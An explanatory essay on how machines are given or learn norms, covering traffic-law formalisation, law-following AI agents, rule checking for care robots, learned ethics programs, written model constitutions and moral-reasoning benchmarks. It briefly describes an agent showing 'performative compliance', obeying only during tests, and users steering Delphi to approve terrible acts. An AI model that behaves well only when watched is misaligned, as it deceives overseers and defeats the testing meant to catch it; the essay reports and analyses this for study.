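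The phrase "as a rule" also needs a precise definition. Maierhofer and colleagues make an exception when another car cuts in and suddenly shortens the gap, giving the rear car three seconds to restore it. Three seconds seems reasonable, but the number comes from the researchers' own list of parameters.

Rizaldi and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, and found that the simple formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² without delay, while the front car brakes at only 5 m/s². The rear car would stop in 56 metres and the front car in 62, so a comparison of stopping distances would allow almost any gap. But the rear car starts out faster and gains about four metres on the front car before their speeds become equal. If the gap is shorter than that, the cars collide while both are still moving. Rizaldi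 and colleagues give a different formula for such cases and prove that their complete checker never misses a collision under its assumptions.

The choice of numbers also affects how law-abiding human drivers appear. Maierhofer and colleagues checked recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways and found that 63% always kept a safe distance. Rizaldi and colleagues found a safe distance at 99.7% of almost four million recorded moments on an American highway. This doesn't show that Germans drive worse, because the first study counted vehicles rather than moments, and the second judged drivers as if they could react instantly.

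Maierhofer and colleagues think that traffic law is vague because courts often lack exact evidence, and that automated cars can do without this vagueness because they record their surroundings. Better records would help a court find out how large the gap between two cars was, but not decide how bad a road or how weak a set of brakes the driver should have allowed for. Rizaldi and Althoff, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), go further and argue that a car that provably obeys the formal rules cannot be responsible for a collision. But the proof would show only that the car kept the distance its engineers had chosen, and a court could still find that distance insufficient.

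### Laws that drivers are expected to break

Some traffic laws are easy to formalise but awkward to obey. For example, a car can tell from its own position whether it has crossed a solid centre line. But if a delivery van breaks down in a narrow street with such a line, most human drivers will check that nothing is coming and drive round it, relying on the police not to care. Unlike a car that swerves to avoid a fallen cyclist, they probably have no emergency justification, because nobody is in danger.

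The designer of an automated car could program it never to cross the line. The car would then wait behind the van, perhaps for hours, and an ambulance might be stuck in the queue behind it. The car could ask a remote human operator for permission, but the law doesn't allow the operator to cross the line either.

The designer could instead write an exception for stationary obstacles, but would then have to decide how long the van must stand still before it counts as an obstacle and how much of the oncoming lane must be clear. These may be good rules, but no legislature has passed them. The exception also won't cover a farmer leading a cow along the road unless the designer includes slow-moving obstacles.

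The designer could also allow violations but try to keep them small. With some versions of temporal logic, the designer can measure how far a car is from satisfying a rule, and Esterle and colleagues suggest that this could help to relax a requirement. Driving half a metre over the line for three seconds would then count as a smaller violation than driving down the wrong side of the street. The danger is that a program that weighs violations against delay might also cross the line to save ten seconds behind a cyclist.

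Copying human drivers isn't safe either. Only 37% of the vehicles in Maierhofer and colleagues' data obeyed all eight rules they tested, and most violations involved speeding or following too closely, which are bad habits rather than sensible exceptions. The best option is probably for the designer to propose an exception and a public authority to approve it before the car uses it. That takes longer, but it leaves the decision to someone entitled to change the law, who could give human drivers the same permission.

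### Law-following AI

All these methods require somebody to translate the law first. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, search for changes in the law and consult human lawyers about hard cases. The article argues that AI agents able to do anything a human expert can do at a computer should serve their users only within the law, especially in government and other high-stakes settings.

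Suppose a company asks an agent to find out what a competitor plans to charge next year. The request is legal, but the agent discovers that it could get the answer by guessing a password. A law-following agent would look for another way, and if the company told it to use the password, it would refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that would do whatever it was told. They worry most about governments using henchmen, because the law often protects officials and the state from being sued. A henchman would lack the conscience and fear of prison that may lead a human official to refuse an illegal order.

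One proposal would have the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that fulfil them. The agents would have duties without rights and, unlike companies, would not be legal persons. Their duties would include core parts of constitutional and criminal law, so the proposal doesn't depend on agents obeying every parking regulation.

Some engineers use language models without relying on them to interpret the law. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes what an automated car should do, and a separate check compares the proposal with formal traffic rules, including the safe-distance rule. The stated reason is that a model may interpret rules in its instructions ambiguously. A formal check is the better choice when a rule can be reduced to agreed numbers. It would not help the agent with the password, which needs to know whether using the password would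 count as unauthorised access.

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge. It gives several reasons for preferring law to moral values chosen by developers. Democratic legislatures enact laws, people know where to find them, and courts can settle disagreements about what they mean.

The participants also discussed how strictly an agent should obey the law. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Automated monitoring could similarly enforce Europe's data protection law more aggressively than its legislators ever expected. The proceedings conclude that agents should probably not obey perfectly, at least for many laws. This may be right about the solid line, but it weakens the argument from democracy, because somebody other than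 the legislature then has to decide which laws an agent may break.

### The letter and the purpose of the law

The workshop also left open whether an agent should follow the words of a law or its purpose, the question Hart and Fuller disputed. A language model could probably classify a war memorial as no threat to people walking in the park, but the model's developers would no longer have a list of exceptions that anyone could inspect.

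Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that problems arise whether an agent follows the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may find a loophole that satisfies the wording but defeats the law's aim. Following the spirit requires the agent to work out that aim using moral and social judgement, so its developers still face the problem of giving it good values.

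The point about loopholes is convincing, but the other point goes a little too far, because understanding a law's purpose doesn't require sharing it. A judge can see that the law about railway stations is aimed at people who take up the benches all night, even if the judge doesn't think they deserve a fine. Still, laws often have several purposes, and when they conflict, the agent or its developers must decide which matters more.

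An agent could also predict what a court would decide, which is a useful guide to whether an action is legal, according to the proceedings. Holmes's bad man makes the same prediction to find out what he can get away with, whereas a law-following agent would use it to find out what the law requires. The agent would have to predict whether the court would find the act lawful. Predicting only whether the court would punish it would bring back the problem of excuses, because a court can excuse an unlawful act.

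Prediction may be most useful for standards such as reasonable care, or Britain's requirement that automated cars be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The proceedings describe a study of how people and language models judge whether someone was negligent in leaving out a precaution. Both gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, although most legal scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. So a model's predictions can apparently match a jury's judgement, including its bias. It is also unclear whether an agent should be held to a human standard, since it may be able to take precautions that no person could.

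### Duties without personhood

Hernandez Delgado thinks the legal part of the proposal is the easiest to carry out, because some things already have legal duties without being persons. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts have their own tax identity and separate assets, and people can bring claims against them. Both need a regulator's approval to operate. An AI agent could likewise have a fund to pay fines and compensation, and be required to get a certificate before use and again after major retraining.

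These examples show that the arrangement is legally possible, but an investment fund has human managers who don't want to lose their jobs. A fine paid from an agent's fund would compensate victims and might worry whoever put in the money, but it is unclear why it would affect the agent. Some workshop participants also feared that making agents responsible would draw attention away from the developers.

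Others thought that duties without any rights would be unworkable, because a court might have to allow an agent a lawyer, an appeal and some of the defences that people have before it could fairly find that the agent had broken the law. The proceedings accept this objection but suggest that agents would still need far fewer rights than people.

Many crimes also depend on what the offender intended. Half the workshop participants thought a court should try to discover what a human offender actually had in mind, and half thought it should attribute whatever intention best explained the person's behaviour. For AI systems, most favoured some form of the second approach, which at least doesn't require a court to decide whether a machine has experiences.

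Hernandez Delgado mainly objects that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably follow the law, whatever its legal status. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents won't obey the law by default. She thinks their case for law over moral values is incomplete because they don't explain why it would be any easier to make an agent stick to laws than to values. An agent might learn to behave lawfully only during tests, which she calls "performative compliance". Such an agent really would be Holmes's bad man, since it would obey only when it might be caught. She recommends testing whether agents still obey when circumstances change, monitoring them after release and restricting what they can do.

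## What happens when a machine's norms conflict while it is running?

Two sensible norms can require opposite actions at the same moment. Designers want to find such conflicts before the machine runs, but they also have to decide what it should do about the ones they miss.

One well-developed method uses SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Radu Calinescu presented the method at the tutorial that Scallan attended.

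### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, explain the method with a robot that helps a person get dressed at home. It has five steps:

1. People choose the broad principles that matter for the robot's job, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
2. They find something the robot can do that stands in for each principle. Following spoken instructions stands in for autonomy, and voice recognition makes it possible. This gives a first rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
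3. Users, carers, lawyers and others look for concerns. For example, the user may be undressed.
4. They identify the principles in conflict, here autonomy and privacy, and decide which matters more in that situation.
5. They add an exception. The robot opens the curtains *unless* the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why.

A new exception may raise new concerns, so the group returns to step 3. Under a later version of the rule, the machine opens the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed. The finished rules have the form "when this happens, do that within this time, unless an exception applies", much like the defeasible rules that programmers use to encode statutes.

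### A fall in the kitchen

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the method to a prototype robot. It helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help in an emergency. In plain English, two of its rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call for help within 2 minutes.
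- When a person is on the floor, call for help within 4 minutes, unless she does not agree to this, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose a woman falls at 12:00 and tells her robot not to call anyone, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. One of the robot's rules requires a call by 12:03, but another forbids one until 12:04, so the robot will break a rule whatever it does.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The robot then has at least a minute left to call, no matter how soon the alarm follows the fall. This removes the conflict, but it weakens her refusal when there is no fire, because the rules allow the robot to call after one minute. Letting the smoke alarm cancel the ban would be better, which amounts to ranking one rule above the other.

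The second rule also wrongly forbids the robot from calling for help on behalf of an unconscious person, because she can't agree to it. Calinescu and colleagues therefore apply the ban only if she is responsive, which the robot can test by asking whether she is okay. Their later description of how the robot would enforce the repaired rule omits this condition. That may only be loose wording, but a programmer who followed it would reintroduce the fault.

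A confused person needs a further condition, since she may answer promptly that she is fine because she thinks she is in bed. The rule would then be:

- When a person is on the floor, call for help within 4 minutes, unless she refuses, responds to questions and is not confused, in which case do not call for 1 minute.

The robot also needs some way to detect each of these conditions. If its developers can't provide one, Calinescu and colleagues would want the project cancelled, and they count that as a good outcome.

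### How a program finds faulty rules

People can spot a conflict between two rules by reading them, but conflicts are much harder to spot in a long list. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) asked eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, to write rules for autonomous systems. The eight wrote 233 rules, and a checking program helped to find 40 problems.

The program translates the rules into logic and searches for a sequence of events that would reveal a fault. To find a conflict, it looks for a situation in which the system can no longer avoid breaking a rule. It then shows the user the events that lead to that situation, such as a fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm.

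The program can also find redundant rules, which add nothing to the others. Suppose a fire officer adds a rule that the robot must call for help within 5 minutes of a smoke alarm. The program searches for a way to break this rule while obeying the rest. It finds none, because another rule already requires the robot to call within 2 minutes.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) treats redundancy as the least serious fault and checks for it last. But redundancy can cause problems when somebody changes the rules. If the care home later relaxed the first limit to 10 minutes because toast kept setting off the alarm, the redundant rule, if forgotten, would still require a call within 5 minutes.

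Two other checks need more help from people. To check whether the rules are too strict, someone has to describe something the robot must be able to do, such as calling for help when a person is unconscious. To check whether they are too weak, someone has to describe an outcome the rules should prevent.

Engineers can also check a robot's design against the rules. In an example design from Calinescu and colleagues, the robot prioritizes its current task. The checker produced a sequence of events in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot called for help too late.

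### Enforcing the rules during operation

Runtime enforcement means checking a system's actions against its norms during operation and correcting any action that would violate them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents an enforcer for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. Like other ethical layers, the enforcer is separate from the software that plans the robot's tasks.

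The robot gets heart rate, activity and glucose readings from the patient's smartwatch. It counts exercise repetitions with a camera and asks about preferences through speech or a touchscreen. The enforcement software turns this information into simple conditions. For example, a room is "too warm" at 26 °C or above.

Whenever a condition changes, the enforcer evaluates nine rules. If none applies, the robot continues with its own plan. If one does, the enforcer orders an action, such as alerting a nurse, that overrides the robot's planned tasks.

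One rule tells the robot to show the next exercise after a minute's rest. It has three exceptions, in this order:

1. If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage her.
2. If the robot has already encouraged her, ask her on the screen how she wants to continue.
3. If the exercises have caused physical problems, suspend the session and alert the nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues take their reading of "unless" from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates such rules into classical logic. On this reading, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones are also true. The robot would therefore show the next exercise to a patient who completes every repetition but hurts her shoulder. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order of the exceptions to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and think the robot's ordinary program should deal with severe problems.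 In Calinescu and colleagues' language, the last exception apparently applies whether or not the others do, so the same wording would suspend the session.

The enforcer has no fallback if no acceptable action remains. De Sanctis and colleagues call such a state "ethics-disregarding", meaning that the robot is behaving unacceptably and can't return to acceptable behaviour. They rely on designers to remove conflicts beforehand, for instance by stating that the enforcer must never order the robot to open and close the door at the same time, and testing the rules against this requirement. That is reasonable for nine rules, but any conflict the designers miss can still arise while the robot is working with a patient.

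Conflicts can also arise when a person changes her mind. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that is monitoring a patient's vital signs outdoors when she changes her consent to rule out the monitoring. Stopping would defeat the goal of watching her health, and the controller gets stuck.

### What the tests showed

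The enforcer gave the expected order in all 750 cases that De Sanctis and colleagues simulated. It took 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104, which is fast enough for a robot that reminds people to eat.

However, the expected orders came from the rules themselves, so the test shows only that the software applied the rules correctly. Showing the next exercise to the patient with the hurt shoulder would have counted as a success. The researchers also fed the conditions directly to the system, so they did not test whether a robot can recognise them.

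In a further 5,500 tests on artificial rule sets, the time needed to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The rule sets published so far are small enough that this doesn't matter. The team demonstrated only the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, and without its time limits.

### A fixed order of priority

The simplest way to settle a conflict is to decide in advance which norm comes first. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) do this in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* for a care robot whose user refuses a medicine. If the medicine is critical, preventing harm comes first, so the robot gives the medicine and calls for support. If it is only a vitamin, the user's autonomy comes first, so the robot records the refusal and calls for support after ten refusals.

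A fixed order is quick to apply, and anyone can inspect it. But like the unmanned aircraft's ranking of concerns, it doesn't account for how much is at stake. Townsend and colleagues admit that in a particular case the harm may be minor and the violation of autonomy serious. Like a fixed limit on reminders, their rule for critical medicines treats confused and considered refusals alike, although a competent adult is usually allowed to refuse even life-saving treatment. It also doesn't specify how a robot should give a tablet to someone who won't open her mouth.

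The example also contains a mistake that a conflict checker would not find, because the formal rule is consistent but doesn't match its description in ordinary language. In the description, the robot should wait two hours before giving a critical medicine of moderate or low urgency. The formal version makes this exception only for low urgency, so the robot would give a moderately urgent medicine within a minute. It also requires the robot to act *within* two hours, which would allow it to act immediately.

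### Degrees of distress

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) apply fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to the curtains example. The user scores each kind of garment and chooses the total at which she counts as dressed, 0.8 in this case. A shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) are enough, but a hat and one sock are not.

The program estimates her distress from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. It has a list of rules that link combinations of these to low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress. It works out how well her readings fit each rule and takes a weighted average:

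*D* = Σ *w*ᵢ*D*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *D*ᵢ is the distress level that a rule gives, and *w*ᵢ is how well the readings fit that rule. In the example, *D* is 0.635, which is above the 0.6 threshold for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains even though she is undressed.

This method suits words without a sharp boundary, such as "distressed", and can account for how serious a situation is. But somebody still has to choose the numbers. Assadi and Inverardi say that high distress dominates above 0.6, but they don't give the readings or the arithmetic. If only the rules for medium and high distress applied, their formula would give 0.635 when medium distress has 55% of the weight. With a threshold of 0.65, halfway between medium and high, the curtains would have stayed closed.

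They report no trial with users, and a fast heartbeat can have many causes. The rule might also have the odd effect of letting a woman have the curtains open if she panics, but not if she calmly repeats that she wants them open.

### Asking the person affected

The rehabilitation robot sometimes settles a conflict by asking the patient. If she wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm, the robot asks whether it may leave the door open. The session starts only if she agrees. If she refuses, the robot closes the door and alerts a nurse.

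In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that systems should negotiate with the people they affect, within fixed legal and safety limits, because preferences differ and change too much for designers to settle everything in advance. A drone that monitors the environment might negotiate how much data it collects near people's homes. So far this is a research programme rather than a working system.

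Asking a person respects her autonomy better than guessing from her heart rate, but it takes time, fails when she is unconscious, and can mislead when she is confused. Her answer also doesn't settle what a robot may do to somebody else. Designers have to decide how long consent lasts, too. Calinescu and colleagues note that it may need renewing only after days or weeks, whereas a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second.

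The rule about falls combines asking with a fixed priority. The robot asks first, and if it can't get a reliable answer, it prioritizes her safety. This is probably the best approach for a care robot, provided it can tell when an answer is reliable.

### Who wrote the exceptions?

In all these systems, people make the moral choices and the robot carries them out. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues wanted users, carers, lawyers and members of the public to help write the rules. Prospective users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose the cooking robot's tasks, but the enforcer's developers wrote its rules themselves and revised them after interviewing four academics who had published on SLEEC rules. The limit of ten refused vitamins is only an illustration, and Townsend and colleagues leave it to future work to consult doctors, nurses and carers about such choices.

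No group will foresee every situation. Suppose the woman falls while the pasta is boiling and clearly refuses help. The robot respects her refusal. There is no smoke yet, and no rule tells the robot to turn off the hob. De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rules are complete, so they classify a situation in which no rule applies as ethically acceptable, and their enforcer would not intervene. A checker could have revealed the gap beforehand, but only if somebody had listed an unattended hob as a danger.

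Designers need to decide what a robot should do when a situation looks unusual and it has no rule for it. Stopping is fine for a robot that demonstrates exercises, but not for one lifting a patient out of the bath. Calling a person is often safer, but it takes staff time and works only if the robot can tell that something is unusual.

After an incident, the designers can add the missing rule. De Sanctis and colleagues' system can load new rules without changes to the rest of the robot's software. But a new rule can conflict with the old ones, so somebody has to run the checks again before the robot uses it.

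## Can a machine learn norms instead of being given them?

A handwritten rule covers only the situations its writers thought of. Designers can instead have a machine infer the rule from examples of good decisions, reward it for behaving well, or train it on text about how to behave. This saves them from writing every exception, but they then have to find out what the machine has learned.

### A principle from four patients

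MedEthEx, the Andersons' medical ethics program, learned its principle about patients who refuse treatment from only four cases (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, 2006). In each case, a doctor can try again to persuade the patient or accept the refusal. An ethicist scores both actions for harm, benefit and autonomy, and states which is right. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't, for example because the patient is depressed or misinformed.

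The program subtracts the wrong action's scores from the right action's:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A medicine that might ease a virus's symptoms, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
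| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

It then searches for conditions that cover every right action and no wrong one, a technique called inductive logic programming. If *H*, *G* and *A* are the differences for harm, good and autonomy, one action is better than the other when it meets any of these conditions:

1. *A* ≥ 3
2. *H* ≥ −1, *G* ≥ −3 and *A* ≥ −1
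3. *H* ≥ 1 and *A* ≥ −2
4. *G* ≥ 3 and *A* ≥ −2

The man with cancer can't be cured, but more chemotherapy would give him a few extra months with little pain. Trying again to change his mind scores +1 for avoiding harm, +1 for doing good and −1 for autonomy, while accepting his refusal scores −1, −1 and +1. The differences in favour of trying again are 2, 2 and −2, which meet condition 3. The differences in favour of accepting are −2, −2 and 2, which meet none of the conditions, so the doctor should try again. If the man understood his illness and just didn't want more treatment, accepting would score +2 for autonomy. The difference in autonomy would then be 3, which meets condition 1, so the doctor should accept his refusal.

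Together, the four conditions express the Andersons' principle that a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal only when it is not fully autonomous and enough is at stake. The principle gives an answer in all 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy.

The program could not have learned this by giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results. If the weights are *h*, *g* and *a*, accepting the religious refusal requires 3*a* > 4(*h* + *g*), and trying again with the cancer patient requires *h* + *g* > *a*. Together these give 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight. A weighted sum would work if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 7 instead of 2, but whoever chose the scores would already have decided that such refusals always win.

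The ethicist still has to make the difficult judgements, such as whether the man's denial makes his refusal less than autonomous. The scores also leave out how often the doctor has asked. If a confused woman refuses her heart tablet a second time for the same reason, the scores stay the same, so a care robot using this principle would keep asking.

### Cases that contradict each other

The Andersons later built a more general version, *GenEth*, and tried it on driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and treatment refusals (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). GenEth starts without any duties. An ethicist enters cases and names the features that matter in each. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a wider range of scores. This is an advantage over writing rules by hand, because it makes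 people state how two cases differ.

The driving example concerns when an automated system should take control from a human driver. The ethicist would let a driver speed to hospital with a passenger but would stop one who speeds for no apparent reason. GenEth used six such cases to derive a principle with five alternative conditions. One is that an action is better if it does more to keep the car in its lane, whatever else it does. Another is that it is better if it does more to prevent imminent harm.

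Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a fallen cyclist. The principle's first condition favors taking control and steering back, while its second favors leaving the driver alone, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases don't cover everything and that more would refine the principle. One case about a cyclist would probably fix this fault, but somebody has to think of it, just as somebody has to think of each handwritten exception.

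Five ethicists each answered 28 questions to test GenEth's principles, and their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140 (88%). One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers (85%). Since 60% of the questions came from the training cases, the test mainly shows that other ethicists accept the verdicts the program learned from. The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment.

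Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, whereas other researchers would have machines learn from public votes. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) presents a care robot, in both simulated and physical form, that chooses its own actions using a principle drawn from cases.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions lead to the highest total. Nobody has to score cases on a list of duties. Designers who want the program to respect a norm usually add a penalty for breaking it or a bonus for following it.

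Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, examines this with a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The robot may push people off the bridge if it collides with them, and people sometimes fall into the water and drown unless it rescues them. Its total reward is

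delivery reward + *w* × (rescue reward − penalty for pushing)

where *w* is the weight of morality relative to the job. An existing method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculates how large *w* must be for the best-scoring behaviour to put morality first. If the robot always began in the same place, 0.53 was enough. To cover every position it rose to 3.56, because a robot one step from its destination needs a strong incentive to turn back for a drowning person.

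A large weight stops the robot from trading a life for a punctual delivery, but not from trading one duty against another. Suppose someone is drowning and another person blocks the bridge. If the robot rushes across, it has a 50% chance of pushing that person off, which carries a penalty of 1, so the expected penalty is 0.5. If it waits a moment, the drowning person dies with probability *p*. If a rescue is worth 5, the expected loss from waiting is 5*p*. The robot will therefore wait when *p* is below 10% and rush when it is above, although its designers may never have considered whether 10% was the right threshold.

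Dargasz objects that a rise in danger from 10% to 11% hardly seems enough to justify pushing somebody into a river. A consequentialist could rightly answer that the threshold has to be somewhere, but the designers should then choose it deliberately. That is hard to do through rewards when the threshold also depends on how the rest of the environment works.

### Learning what counts as a reason

Dargasz's alternative separates deciding what the robot ought to do from learning how to do it. The robot begins with no moral rules and works as follows:

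1. It receives a list of the morally relevant facts, such as "there is a person in the water".
2. It applies its rules, which link facts to duties. If two duties conflict, the higher-ranked rule wins.
3. If the remaining duty is a goal, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that goal takes over the steering. If it is a prohibition, the robot carries on with its delivery, but a filter blocks any action likely to break the prohibition.
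4. If the robot does something wrong, a "moral judge" tells it which duty it neglected and which fact gave rise to that duty. The robot adds this as a new rule and ranks it above the rules it had just followed.

The rules are defeasible, like those in legal programs, and people can read them. The simulated robot learned not to push people off the bridge, to rescue people from the water, and to put rescues first. In 1,000 test runs, it delivered every package and carried out a rescue in all 631 runs where someone fell in. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, always when the two duties conflicted.

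A robot trained with the weighted reward did better. Somebody fell in during 874 of its 1,000 runs, and the robot rescued them every time without pushing anyone. It had learned that it could wait for the person on the bridge to move and still arrive in time. It had also learned where people tended to fall in, and waited there.

Dargasz defends the stricter robot by arguing that its judge had no information about how long a person could stay afloat. This is a fair defence of the judge, but the robot's rules can't take such information into account even when it is available. In a harsher version of the test, every run began with a conflict, and a person in the water had a 30% chance of drowning at each step. The robot still rushed every time, pushing people off the bridge 450 times and completing only 413 rescues. Dargasz acknowledges that ignoring probabilities is a serious limitation.

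Having separate parts made the reason-based robot easier to adapt when Dargasz moved the place where people fell in. Both robots then failed at most rescues. The reason-based robot needed only its rescue network retrained, whereas the other robot needed a new weight and complete retraining. On a larger map, the program that calculates the weight had not finished after two hours.

The judge in these experiments was a program containing the two rules and their ranking, so the robot recovered rules that somebody had already written. This shows that the learning procedure works, but not that it would produce sensible rules from the comments of real people, who may contradict one another. The duties the robot learned also differed from the judge's. The judge required the robot to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the robot learned only to avoid actual collisions, because the penalty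 was for collisions. It could also push one person into the water on its way to rescue another, and then rescue the person it had pushed before the other, because that person was nearer.

### Written norms for language models

The Andersons' programs and Dargasz's robot work with a few features that somebody chose in advance, while language models can take almost any situation described in words. Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, was an early model built specifically for moral judgement. They trained it on about 1.7 million judgements, mostly of everyday behaviour, and it answered a description of an action with a short verdict such as "it's rude". Users soon got it to approve of terrible things by adding that these would make everyone happy. Delphi is now mainly of historical interest, because developers train general-purpose models to handle moral questions along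 with everything else.

Some developers write down the norms they want a model to learn. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access Claude models but not all of its specialised ones. According to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues), the document is 84 pages long, explains the reasons for its values and is written primarily for Claude itself. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, Bloomberg, 2026) reports that it relies more on principles than on rigid rules but includes some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons.

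Azar adds that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Synthetic data is text generated for training, such as sample conversations in which an assistant behaves as the constitution recommends. Ranking means comparing several answers to the same request. If a patient wants to skip a heart tablet, for example, the assistant could frighten her into taking it, or it could ask why she doesn't want it and explain the risk. If the second answer ranks higher under the constitution, training makes the model more likely to give answers like it.

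OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August 2026 that clarifies, among other things, how assistants should treat false premises and relate to teenagers. In 2024 the company also described a training method called deliberative alignment. Developers train a model on examples of reasoning that applies written safety policies, then reward answers that another model judges to comply with those policies.

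Anyone can read these documents, but neither is a decision rule like MedEthEx's four conditions. When MedEthEx recommends trying again, a doctor can find the condition that decided the answer and the training case behind it. A language model's answer comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no particular group of them corresponds to a paragraph of the constitution. Changing a condition in MedEthEx changes its next answer, but developers who rewrite the constitution have to train the model further or include the new text in its instructions, and then test whether the change had the intended effect. Training can make the model very unlikely to violate a hard constraint, but it doesn't block violations the way the filter on Dargasz's robot is meant to.

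Michael Anderson raised a similar objection in the 2021 interview by Anderson and colleagues. He doubted that anyone could guarantee ethical behaviour from systems that learn in an opaque way from data nobody has vetted. Written norms partly address the data problem, since developers can use them to select and generate training data, but they don't guarantee ethical behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that a model can learn to apply a norm to new cases. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a small language model on two-option moral dilemmas from a collection of 680. They rewarded it both for choosing the option that fitted a particular ethical theory and for reasoning in that theory's terms. On unseen dilemmas, a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly its choices favoured the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for duty-based ethics. Learning from rewards therefore need not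 make a machine weigh consequences, because designers can reward it for following a duty. But An and Du took the right answers from a larger language model's interpretation of each theory, so the small model may have learned the larger model's tendencies as well as the theory.

### Do language models reason well about morality?

In 2025, Chiu and colleagues published MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas with marking schemes written by professional philosophers. A typical scheme lists 10 to 30 things a good analysis should contain, each weighted by importance. A language model grades each answer by checking whether it contains them. Even the best models tested did worse than Chiu and colleagues had expected.

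Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this was unfair. The philosophers had to list every consideration that mattered, whereas the models had to write an ordinary answer, which nobody would expect to mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write marking schemes too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and measured how much of the philosophers' schemes they captured. They compared this with the models' scores for ordinary answers:

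| Model | Share captured in its own marking scheme | Score for its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |

They also found fault with the philosophers' criteria. By their count, 44% broke MoReBench's own requirement that criteria be general, and rewriting these raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. In a comparison of 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, considerations found only in the models' schemes outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' by 2.26 to 1. That doesn't necessarily make the models' schemes better, since, as Zhu and Lazar themselves say, moral reasoning is not a matter of listing as many considerations as possible.

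The last row of the table is a reason for caution. Mistral 7B is a small, old model whose ordinary answers were much worse than the other three models', yet its marking schemes captured more than Gemini's. Perhaps even small models can identify what matters in a dilemma but are bad at combining it into an answer, or perhaps a long list of familiar concerns such as honesty, consent and harm will match most of what a philosopher writes. Either way, the experiment is much better evidence that models can list moral considerations than that they can weigh them.

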